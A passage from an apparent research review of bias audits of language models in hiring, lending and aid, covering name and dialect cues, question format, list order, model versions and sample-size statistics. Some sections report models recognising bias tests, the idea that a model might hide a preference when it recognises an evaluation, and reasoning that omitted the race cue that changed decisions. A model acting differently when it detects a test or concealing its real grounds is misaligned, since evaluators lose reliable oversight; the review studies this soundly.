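Dialect attracted attention after a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), the models in that study expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when the prompt mentioned race, but negative ones when only dialect implied it. The contrast was greater in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were newer and had been trained with human feedback. Keita and colleagues add that African American English led the models to suggest less prestigious jobs. The models are now outdated, but the study showed why an audit that only states a person's race can miss a bias.

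Later tests confirm that dialect and stated identity have different effects, but they don't show that dialect always brings worse treatment. Haq and Saldías gave two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia to complete. Some prompts stated that the user was Black, white or Singaporean, and others gave the instruction in African American English or Singaporean English. When the prompt used a dialect, the models refused less often and their answers were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text, but more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion.

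The design makes these differences hard to attribute to dialect alone. The prompts that stated an identity also gave the user's gender and occupation, which the dialect prompts omitted. The African American English instruction opened with "Yo" and spelled "with" as "wif", so the models may have reacted to slang or informality. Haq and Saldías drafted the wording with a language model's help and checked it against linguistic guides, but they acknowledge that it may not match how native speakers write.

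Tonneau and colleagues were more careful on this point. A language model translated their prompts, and a native speaker then reviewed all 546 distinct pieces of text and corrected two. Their comparison is still asymmetric, because the "white" version was standard English, which people of every race write. Both studies compare a marked dialect with an unmarked standard.

### How a bundle of cues can mislead

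Keita and colleagues took the opposite approach and combined several cues to make each candidate's identity clear. They made twelve versions of each résumé, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. When told to consider the entire profile, the models estimated a higher average salary for the male versions in all 60 combinations of model, group and recruiter role.

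The sixty results go in the same direction, but they are not independent confirmations. The same contrast between male and female wording appeared in all six groups, so it could have shifted every result the same way.

The first checks found little sign that wording caused the male advantage, but they could not rule it out. The advantage remained for every model and role when both versions of a résumé had the same leadership phrase, and all the variation in wording within each gender's versions explained at most 0.3 per cent of the variation in the gap. However, male versions always took their opening adjective and colleague's comment from a male list, and female versions from a female list, so the checks could not show what would happen if a woman's résumé had the male wording.

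The crossed experiment varied the header (name, title and pronouns) and the wording separately. When the models played the less experienced recruiter, three responded significantly to the header, which accounted for 32 per cent of the total gap in Mistral, 36 per cent in Llama and 59 per cent in DeepSeek. The results differed when the models played a senior expert with fairness training.

| Model, as senior expert | Male instead of female header | Male instead of female wording | Both changes |
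|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.19% (not significant) | +1.49% | +1.29% |
| DeepSeek | +0.45% (not significant) | +1.51% | +1.96% |
| Llama | +1.99% | +1.68% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +0.47% (not significant) | +2.85% | +3.32% |

The full bundle again produced a male advantage in all four models, but only Llama responded significantly to the header. Changing only the header produced just one significant difference in the share of warm or assertive adjectives in the models' written rationales, out of sixteen tested across models and roles. That difference went against the usual stereotype.

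Titles can signal marital status as well as gender. Some women had the title "Mrs." and others had "Ms." The choice significantly changed the salary gap only in GPT-3.5, by $570 for the less experienced recruiter. An auditor who does not want to test marital status should use "Ms." throughout.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest precaution is to use many names for each group, so that no unusual name decides the result. Using too few names also makes the estimate less certain, and the extra model calls cost little. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) used 50 names for each of six combinations of race and gender. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 distinct full names for each racial or ethnic group, with no name on more than twelve résumés.

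But longer lists include worse names. Tonneau and colleagues took the 50 names most strongly associated with each group in each source. In the list from Elder and Hayes (2023), the Black women's names include Leticia, Mayra and Noemi, which many Americans would take to be Hispanic. A source that ranks names by how exclusively one race uses them can instead select names that suggest a narrower group. The list from Rosenman and colleagues (2023), based on voter files, includes Avrohom and Yitzchok among its white men's names and Fatou among its Black women's names. The first two suggest Orthodox Jews and the third suggests a West African family. The same problem may explain why the models in Wang and colleagues' study described most people with supposedly typical white names as Jewish.

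For some groups, there is no long list of distinctive first names. An and Rudinger required that more than half of a name's bearers belong to the group, and they could not find any American Indian or Alaska Native first name that qualified. An auditor who wants to include such a group has to use a cue other than first names.

Pretesting removes names that people or models fail to recognise. A model needs only a few questions per name, but pretesting can make the class problem worse because the best-recognised Black names come from less educated families. The auditor should therefore pretest names on both people and the model, and ask about class, birthplace, age and familiarity as well as race.

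Researchers can address that problem by matching names on class. In the New York records, 91.8 per cent of boys called DaQuan and 92.1 per cent of boys called Jabari had Black mothers. Only 12.8 per cent of DaQuan's mothers had any college education, compared with 56.8 per cent of Jabari's. A researcher could compare Jabari with a white name given by mothers with a similar level of education. However, this weakens the racial signal, since people recognised the Black names from the most educated families as Black only 59.5 per cent of the time. A smaller gap with such names could mean either that class caused part of the original gap or that fewer readers noticed the applicant's race. Measuring how often readers recognise the names as Black helps to distinguish these explanations.

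Using several types of cue guards against conclusions that depend on just one. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting each cue separately, along with the range across cues, because a pooled average would hide reversals between cues. The results may conflict, however, and no statistical rule can determine which to believe. It helps to give most weight to the cues the system will encounter in use. A résumé screener receives names and memberships, while a medical chatbot receives dialect and earlier conversations more often than a declaration of race.

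Researchers can check how much a result depends on any one name by leaving out each name in turn and recalculating, which requires no new data. Morla and colleagues did this for all 30 of their names, using the average spread between the highest and lowest scores that one profile received under six names. In hiring, removing Allison Schroeder changed the spread most, by 3.29 points out of 100. In lending and triage, which used five-point scales, the largest change was 0.42. They conclude that no single name accounts for the result. But 0.42 is a considerable change when the whole spread was mostly below 0.9, and with only five names per group, one odd choice can easily distort the result.

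They also removed both people called Schroeder, because Geoffrey Schroeder was the hardest name to pronounce. White men's names had scored lowest in all four hiring tests with a significant difference between groups, and they still did in three of the four after the removal. This kind of check can reveal the effect of one unusual name, but not of a trait that all the names share. If every Black name on the list suggests a poor family, the class signal remains after removing any one of them.

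### When the source of the effect matters

One reply to these objections is that employers also respond to everything a name signals. An employer may reject an applicant named Lakisha because of her race, her assumed class or her unfamiliar name, and she loses the interview in every case. A company that screens applicants with a language model will give it real names with all their associations. To predict how the model will treat people with those names, an auditor needs the name's total effect. Subtracting the part due to class would understate the difference in treatment.

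Fryer and Levitt asked whether a name affects a person's life beyond the first screening. After controlling for family background, they found no convincing evidence that a distinctively Black name made later outcomes worse. They reason that an employer who discriminates will see the applicant's race at the interview anyway, so the name affects the timing of a rejection more than its likelihood. Their reasoning depends on the same employer making both decisions. If a biased model screens applicants for an unbiased employer, a name could keep someone from a job they would otherwise have got.

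The reply holds only for people who have the names used in the audit. Gaddis reports that 18.9 per cent of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did. Many of the others had names such as Ashley or Anthony, which mothers in both groups often chose. An audit with distinctive names cannot show how a model treats applicants with these common names, whose race may appear elsewhere in the application or not at all.

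The source of the effect also matters to a developer who wants to remove it. If a model scores names lower because they consist of several tokens, training it to avoid racial stereotypes may leave the gap in place. An and Rudinger argue that developers need to address both causes, since groups with longer names will otherwise remain at a disadvantage.

An auditor can avoid overclaiming by stating which cue produced the result, without settling the harder question of whether any experiment can isolate race itself. "The model gave lower scores to applicants with these 50 names" is a finding about the names. To say that the model gave lower scores to Black applicants, the auditor also needs evidence that the names represent those applicants and that other cues produce similar results.

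## Why audits of similar models disagree: question format, test recognition and model version

Two teams can audit the same version of a model and reach opposite conclusions. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation.

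Other audits from the same period conflict in similar ways. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that turn whole texts into embeddings. They put different names on more than 500 résumés and selected the 10 per cent that best matched each job description. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1 per cent of tests.

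Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 for advice about a named person, such as what to pay for the person's bicycle or what starting salary to offer. They combined 42 prompts with 40 names and ran each combination 100 times. White men's names got the best outcomes and Black women's names got the worst. Five other models gave similar results.

In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) found opposite gender gaps with two kinds of question. They gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 lists of eight first names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and asked which candidate to hire. White women's names were the most frequent choice in 28 of 40 occupations for GPT-3.5 and in 26 for Llama 3. But when the models read one biography at a time, they recommended lower salaries for women than for men in nearly every occupation with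 a significant gap. These gaps averaged 0.73 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 1.17 per cent for Llama 3.

In *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 scored ten résumés from 1 to 100 under 32 names. When asked simply for a rating, the model scored résumés with white names 0.75 to 1.14 points higher than those with names from the other three groups. When the model was asked how likely it was to interview or hire the candidate, race had no significant effect on the scores.

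In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. In their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they report that all five models gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, Black men's chances would fall by 1.4 percentage points.

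| Audit | Task | Models | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Match résumés to job descriptions | Three embedding models | White names favoured | Men's names favoured |
| Salinas and colleagues | Suggest a price, salary or probability | GPT-4 and five others | White names favoured | Men's names favoured |
| Nghiem and colleagues, hiring | Choose one name from a list | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 | White names favoured | Women's names favoured |
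| Nghiem and colleagues, salaries | Set a salary for one candidate | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 | White men's names favoured when there was no biography | Men's names favoured |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Score a résumé from 1 to 100 | GPT-3.5 | White names slightly favoured with one of three questions | No significant overall gap |
| An, Huang and colleagues | Score a résumé from 0 to 100 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three others | Black men penalised by most models | Women's names favoured |

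All these models date from 2024 or earlier and have since been replaced, so the results are historical. The disagreement still matters because auditors continue to use the same methods. It also extends beyond the table, since Tamkin et al. and Gaebler et al. found that models of this period favoured women and most minority groups. Three possible explanations are question format, the model's recognition that it is being tested, and model version.

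### Rating, ranking and dividing money

The two tests by Nghiem and colleagues suggest that format matters, but they also differed in other ways. One concerned hiring and the other pay, and the hiring lists gave only the candidates' names. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) kept the materials the same and changed the question.

The materials were 600 appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education. Lukk wrote 75 texts by hand, using 1.3 million real crowdfunding campaigns as a guide, and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. The 40 names came from a set that people had rated, and Lukk chose names that seemed similarly competent and hardworking. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then did three tasks:

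- rate the priority of one appeal from 1 to 5
- rank several appeals by priority
- divide $10,000 among several appeals

Lukk used both transparent and disguised prompts for ranking and dividing. In a transparent audit of race, each prompt repeats the same appeal under four names, so the comparison is obvious. In a disguised audit, the four people also have different problems, so no single prompt looks like a bias test. The researcher rotates the names, appeals and positions across prompts.

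| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White name, appeal 1 | Black name, appeal 2 | Hispanic name, appeal 3 | Asian name, appeal 4 |
| 2 | Black name, appeal 3 | White name, appeal 4 | Asian name, appeal 1 | Hispanic name, appeal 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic name, appeal 4 | Asian name, appeal 3 | White name, appeal 2 | Black name, appeal 1 |
| 4 | Asian name, appeal 2 | Hispanic name, appeal 1 | Black name, appeal 4 | White name, appeal 3 |

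Across the four prompts, every group has each appeal once and each position once. Suppose the amount a person receives is the sum of an appeal effect, a position effect and a name effect. Then for each group

average amount = average appeal effect + average position effect + name effect

The appeal and position averages are the same for all four groups, so subtracting one group's average from another's leaves only the difference between their name effects, plus chance variation.

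When models rated appeals one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When models ranked appeals together, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions behind white claimants and Hispanic claimants 0.044 behind, though the Hispanic gap was not statistically significant. The rankings showed no detectable difference between Black and white claimants. Lukk concludes that the format can change the direction of bias, but the evidence for a reversal is clear only for Asian claimants, whose gaps were tiny in both formats.

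The results for money depended heavily on whether the prompts were transparent or disguised. With transparent prompts, the typical model gave everyone the same amount in every comparison of race or gender. Grok 4.20 was the main exception, splitting the money equally in only 32 to 38 per cent of prompts that varied race. With disguised prompts, the median rate of equal splitting was 2 per cent for race and 28 per cent for gender. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, and the gender gap from $25 to $102. The racial gap in disguised prompts was about 5 per cent of the $2,500 each person would receive in an equal four-way split.

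These averages count the size of each model's gap but not its direction, so they don't show which group lost money. They also include chance differences, which can't cancel out when every gap is counted as positive. Some of the increase from $36 to $121 may be noise, because a model that weighs four different appeals produces many chance differences and one that always splits the money equally produces none. A placebo test, which repeats the disguised comparison with names from only one group, would show how much of the increase is noise.

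The stated reason for a person's need mattered more than their name. Models gave an average of $469 more to people whose hardship had an external cause, such as a layoff, than to people who had caused their own hardship.

### Testing the reversal in other decisions

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four with ties allowed. Before collecting data, the researchers chose as their main test whether the gap between Black and white names in hiring would change direction between rating and ranking.

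It did not, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a reversal as large as Lukk's. Vohra and Ravikiran also planned 36 comparisons. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women's names with men's, in three fields and three formats. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about two of 36 tests would look significant by chance even if the models ignored names. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

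p(k) ≤ 0.05 × k/36

The k smallest p-values then count as significant. None of the 36 comparisons passed.

There were still hints of a small rating advantage for Black-named applicants, who scored 0.047 points higher than white-named ones in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, about half the gap Lukk had found. Both differences were significant only before the correction. When the researchers let two of the models reason before answering, their hiring gap fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, but this was only an exploratory test.

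The strength of this null result depends on the detection floor, the smallest group difference that the study could reliably have found. For hiring rankings, the floor was initially 0.251 positions, nearly four times Lukk's Asian gap of 0.067. After seeing this result, the researchers added 600 sets of applications, which lowered the floor to 0.074.

The study then used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a difference as large as a chosen margin. The test succeeds if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within that margin of zero. With a margin of 0.067 ranking positions, it succeeded in hiring, where the estimated gap between Black and white names was 0.008 and the end of the interval farthest from zero was 0.052. In lending and triage, the smallest gaps the study could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232, so it neither found nor ruled out a ranking penalty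 of 0.067.

Even in hiring, the exclusion is narrower than it appears. The margin came from Lukk's result for Asian claimants, but the test compared Black and white applicants, for whom Lukk found no ranking gap. The planted disparities also give limited reassurance, because the analysis reliably recovered only those of 0.25 positions or more.

When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's original appeals on their five models, the estimates pointed in the same directions as Lukk's. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions lower than white claimants and Black claimants scored 0.193 points higher, but both confidence intervals included zero. They suggest that something in the aid materials may produce the reversal, but they can't say what.

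Another possible explanation is that Lukk's instructions required a strict ranking, which forces an arbitrary choice between identical appeals. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in Vohra and Ravikiran's recalculation of Lukk's data, the Asian gap was larger in disguised prompts, where the appeals differed, than in transparent ones (0.075 positions against 0.050).

### The effect of being listed first

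The order of the candidates had a clearer effect than their names. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so order did not demonstrably matter more than race or gender.

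An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could therefore mistake a position effect of 0.11 for racial bias. That effect is larger than the 0.067 gap Lukk found for Asian claimants. Rotating the order prevents this error. Lukk varied the positions of the names, as did Nghiem and colleagues. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* also examines order separately when models choose between two candidates.

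Vohra and Ravikiran found that list position had an effect that rivalled demographic effects, but they found no significant difference between rating and ranking. A later paper, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, wrongly describes the list-position effect as a difference between those two formats.

Audits that show a model one candidate at a time have also produced conflicting results. Tamkin and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues found advantages for minorities, while Armstrong and colleagues and Salinas and colleagues found penalties. List position and the choice between rating and ranking can't explain this conflict, because all four audits showed candidates individually. The way a model submitted its answer also made no difference in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, which found no significant racial gap whether the model wrote text or used a software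 function, as it might in a company's screening system.

### Why models tie identical applications

If a model splits money equally in an obvious bias test but unequally in a disguised one, it may be hiding a preference. Lukk considers this possible and cites research showing that models often recognise evaluations. Lukk gives two other explanations. The model may have learned from bias tests in its training data how to answer similar prompts, without inferring anyone's purpose. Or it may split the money equally because that is the right response to identical needs.

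Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking experiment shows why ties alone can't settle this. Some sets repeated the same application under names from four racial groups. Others repeated one application under names from a single group, but gave each candidate a different hobby or neighbourhood. The remaining sets contained different applications, with names from four racial groups or, as a placebo, from one.

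The researchers also showed each model some of the requests it had received and asked what they were for. In one version of the question, the model answered in its own words, and in the other it chose from five options, including a test of fairness or demographic bias.

| Applications in the set | Names | Sets tied | Called a bias test in the model's own words | Called a bias test when offered that option |
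|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Four racial groups | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | One group | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different | Four racial groups | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Different | One group | 0% | 5% | 74% |

The models gave equal ranks to candidates who differed only in a hobby as consistently as they did to candidates who differed only in race, so the ties are not a special response to race. The instructions allowed ties, which are a sensible answer when the applications are equally good.

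The models also described the hobby sets as bias tests. Because every set with identical applications looked like a test, the experiment can't separate the effect of identical content from the effect of test recognition. A tie shows how the model treats identical applications, but not how it would treat applications that differ, and it isn't evidence of a hidden preference.

The two questions about purpose also gave very different recognition rates. With the multiple-choice version, models labelled 74 per cent of the placebo sets as bias tests, although these sets contained no racial comparison. Offering that option evidently made models more likely to choose it. The open version avoids this problem but may miss recognition that a model doesn't state in its answer. Nor has anyone checked the keyword rule used to score the open answers against human judgement.

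Lukk objects that a commitment to equal treatment should not depend on how obvious the comparison is. That is a fair criticism of a model that favours one group in disguised prompts, whatever the reason, but the model can do so without concealing anything. It can avoid comparing four identical appeals by splitting the money equally, but if the appeals differ, it has to weigh one need against another, and a small association with a name may affect the result. Disguised audits are more useful for predicting behaviour because real applications differ from one another, whether or not models recognise tests.

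Test recognition is also a poor explanation for conflicts among audits that show one application at a time. When answering in their own words, the models never called a single-application request a bias test. Recognition rates on the multiple-choice question ranged from 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the placebo results show how much that question inflates recognition. These are recent models, and GPT-3.5 may have responded differently.

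### What realistic context changes

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether a finding of no bias still holds when the prompt looks more like a real hiring task. They changed the names on real information technology résumés and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder about discrimination law to a detailed explanation of fair hiring.

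In the simple version, these instructions worked, as similar ones had for Tamkin and colleagues, and four open models had racial gaps below 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the details came from Meta, the gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Across all the realistic settings, the largest gap in interview rates was 12 points.

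Small changes to the prompt removed the racial gap or brought it back. When the prompt included Meta's details and asked the three commercial models to reason before answering, they showed no measurable gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10 per cent. This stricter test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet because the newer model rejected almost everyone.

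That replacement suggests one possible reason for the changes. Company details and strict criteria can alter how many candidates are borderline, and a small preference has more effect on decisions about those candidates. Researchers would need to compare settings with similar acceptance rates to distinguish this from a change in the preference itself.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but removing those statements left the gaps about the same size. The result also fits poorly with the theory that models hide prejudice against minorities when they recognise a test. If realistic prompts made the test harder to recognise, a hidden preference for white men should have emerged. But Karvonen and Marks did not measure whether the models recognised the test,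 so their study can't show whether recognition affected the results.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Neither race nor gender appeared in the model's written reasoning, so an auditor who read only these explanations would have missed these changes.

Changing the models' internal calculations reduced the gap more reliably than instructions did. A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared average activations for two groups, such as Black and white people, and found the direction that separated them. Let v be an activation, u a direction of length one, and b the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. The adjusted activation is

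v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

After this adjustment, every candidate has the same value, b, along the direction u. The researchers made the adjustment for race and gender in the four open models, which left gaps of less than 2.5 points. They had calculated the directions from a separate set of invented cases, yet the method also reduced gaps when a college affiliation was the only sign of race. This suggests the models were responding to something they associated with race, not just to the spelling or rarity of a name.

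### How results vary with the model version

Gao and colleagues tested whether newer models behave differently from older ones on the same audit. They chose entry-level job postings to match the mix of large employers Kline and colleagues studied. Each posting had four pairs of candidates, for 24,024 pairs in all. Fourteen models from eight providers answered "yes" or "no" to every candidate. For gender, thirteen of the models judged 48,048 pairs.

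The table shows eight of the models. A positive gap favours white or male names, and a negative gap favours Black or female names.

| Model | Year | "Yes" answers in the race test | White minus Black, percentage points | Male minus female, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
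| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (not significant) | −0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, and seven of these results remained significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women. Every model judged the same kinds of candidates with the same prompt, so differences in format can't explain the contrast with GPT-3.5.

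The study provides good evidence that models differ, but weaker evidence of a change between generations, because GPT-3.5 was the only 2023 model it tested. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already favoured women and minorities. The change may therefore have occurred at different times at different companies, or GPT-3.5 may have been unusual.

The later results do not move steadily towards zero either. Gao and colleagues point to OpenAI's models, whose racial gap went from +2.12 to −0.61 and then to a statistically insignificant −0.14. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the panel, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. A model's size may matter as well as its age. The small Llama model had a gap of 3.01 points, while the larger one, released the same year, had almost none.

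Another reason for caution is that GPT-oss-120b's overall strictness changed greatly between tests. It answered "yes" to 13 per cent of candidates in the race test and 45 per cent in the gender test, although the prompt and type of profile were the same. Because the audit compares candidates within each pair, a general change in strictness should not distort the estimated gap. But such a large difference suggests that something changed between the two runs, and the paper does not explain it.

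Differences in model version do not explain several conflicts in the earlier audits. An, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, while Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which might explain some disagreements, but not the opposite findings about the June 2023 version. The later models do not all fit the pattern either, since Salinas and colleagues found disadvantages for Black and female names in GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

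*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) had six models that run on local computers choose between two first names to complete a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were white, popular, older and less stereotypically male. Race had the smallest effect of the four, and the results depended strongly on the sentence. This task differs greatly from judging a résumé, so the findings don't contradict the hiring results, but they show that a reversal of the preference for white names in hiring decisions need not extend to other tasks.

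### Names, wording and missing information

Even with the same models and task, the choice of names can reverse a result. In their main analysis, Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. When they instead used white names about as common as the Black names, 51.9 per cent of tests favoured Black names and only 22.2 per cent favoured white names. Both comparisons are defensible, because realistic name frequencies are closer to what a screening system would receive, while equal frequencies help to separate the effect of race from that of rarity.

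Audit results also depend on the information in the prompt. Salinas and colleagues found that including a relevant number, such as a car's estimated value or a candidate's previous salary, removed the gaps in most situations. Descriptive details sometimes reduced the gaps but sometimes increased them. A relevant number leaves less for the model to infer, so an audit that omits a figure the real system would have can overstate the bias in use.

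Wording may explain why Armstrong and colleagues found a racial gap with one question but not with the other two. However, a significant result for one question and a non-significant result for another don't show that the questions had different effects. To show that, researchers have to test the difference directly, as Vohra and Ravikiran did for their reworded hiring prompts.

To find out why two audits disagree, researchers would have to run both sets of materials on the same model version and then swap one feature at a time, such as the names or the question. Vohra and Ravikiran began to do this by running Lukk's appeals on their own models, but their 2,500 requests gave estimates too imprecise to show which feature mattered.

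## Working out how much data each method needs

Language models answer partly at random, so every count and every gap between groups has a margin of error. A researcher who estimates that margin before collecting data can tell how small a bias the study could detect and whether a result of "no difference" would be informative.

### How precise a count is

Suppose a model writes about a group with probability p, and a researcher samples n outputs. The standard error, which is the typical chance error in the observed share, is

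standard error = √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

The observed share falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true share about 95 per cent of the time. With 100 outputs and a true share of 50 per cent, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the margin is 9.8 points either way. A researcher who finds 58 women in 100 stories about engineers therefore can't rule out a true share of 50 per cent.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the margin takes four times as many outputs. The margin is wider for the difference between two models, because each model's share has its own chance error.

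| Outputs per model | Margin for one share near 50% | Margin for the difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17.9 points | 25.3 points |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 13.9 points |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 6.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 1.4 points |

These margins don't work for very rare groups. If a group appears in none of n outputs, its true share could still be as high as about 3/n. Mickel and colleagues collected 200 outputs per occupation from prompts that named no gender. When a model never wrote about a non-binary person in an occupation, the true share there could have been as high as about 1.5 per cent. If a model never wrote about a non-binary person in any of the 63 occupations, pooling the outputs lowers the limit on the average share across occupations to about 0.02 per cent.

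### Why a balanced model can get a biased score

Some scores are too high on average, however carefully the researcher counts. Neutrality, the average gap between men's and women's shares within each occupation, is one of them. Suppose a model makes each electrician a man or a woman with equal probability, and a researcher samples 30 stories. The split will be exactly 15 to 15 only about 14 per cent of the time. A split of 18 men to 12 women scores 0.2, and so does the reverse, so these chance errors don't cancel out. For a perfectly balanced model,

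expected neutrality ≈ √[2 ÷ (πn)]

Sampling error alone would give a balanced model an average score of about 0.15 with 30 outputs per occupation and 0.10 with 64, the two sample sizes that Lum and colleagues used. Averaging over their 40 occupations makes the score vary less between runs but doesn't remove this error. With 30 outputs per occupation, a balanced model would score between about 0.11 and 0.18 in 95 per cent of runs, so it would consistently look biased.

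| True share of men in every occupation | True neutrality | Expected score, 30 outputs | Expected score, 64 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The error is largest for the least biased models and can change their ranking. Lum and colleagues sampled 30 outputs from the Llama 2 models and 64 from the Flan-PaLM models. If a Llama 2 model and a Flan-PaLM model were equally balanced, the Llama 2 model would score about 0.05 higher, and so look more biased, because of its smaller sample. Discarding outputs without gendered pronouns shrinks the sample and raises the score further.

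Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, had proved the general result. They studied measures of how much a model's accuracy varies between groups, but the mathematics also applies to counts. For the variance between groups, they derived the exact size of the error:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

A researcher can therefore estimate the sampling variance and subtract it. Lum, Zhang and Bower warn that the bootstrap, a common way to calculate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, adds sampling noise of its own, so their "double-corrected" estimator subtracts that noise too. On a standard income dataset, disparities that had looked statistically significant no longer did after the correction.

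For neutrality, a simple remedy is to square each occupation's gap and correct the square. If d is the observed gap between men's and women's shares,

corrected squared gap = (nd² − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

For 18 men and 12 women, d² is 0.04, but the corrected value is 0.007. The researcher then averages the corrected values over occupations, keeping any negative ones so that errors can cancel. The skew and stereotype scores don't need this correction because they keep the direction of each gap.

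### Testing the gap in a matched audit

The gap in a matched audit is (b − c)/n, where b and c count the two kinds of discordant pair and n counts all pairs. Its standard error is

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n

For GPT-3.5 in the audit by Gao and colleagues, b was 953, c was 443 and n was 24,024, so the gap was 2.12 percentage points. The standard error is 0.155 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.82 to 2.43 points.

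McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the uneven split. If the cue makes no difference on average, a discordant pair is equally likely to favour either group, like the toss of a coin. The difference b − c then has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √(b + c). Dividing the difference by this standard deviation and squaring the result gives the test statistic, with a small correction because the counts are whole numbers:

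χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

For GPT-3.5, the statistic is 509²/1,396, or 185.6. A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so chance is not a credible explanation for the gap. The 22,628 pairs with matching decisions don't affect the statistic, but they do count when the gap is expressed as a share of all pairs.

When there are few discordant pairs, the researcher should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. If there are five and all favour the same group, the two-sided p-value is 0.063, and if there are six it is 0.031. An audit with fewer than six discordant pairs therefore can't produce a significant result at the 0.05 level, however many pairs it tests.

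### How many pairs an audit needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level. If each group had its own separate applications, with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed would be

applications per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

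To detect a gap between 51 and 49 per cent, an auditor would need about 9,800 applications per group. In a matched audit, the number depends on the discordant share q and the gap g:

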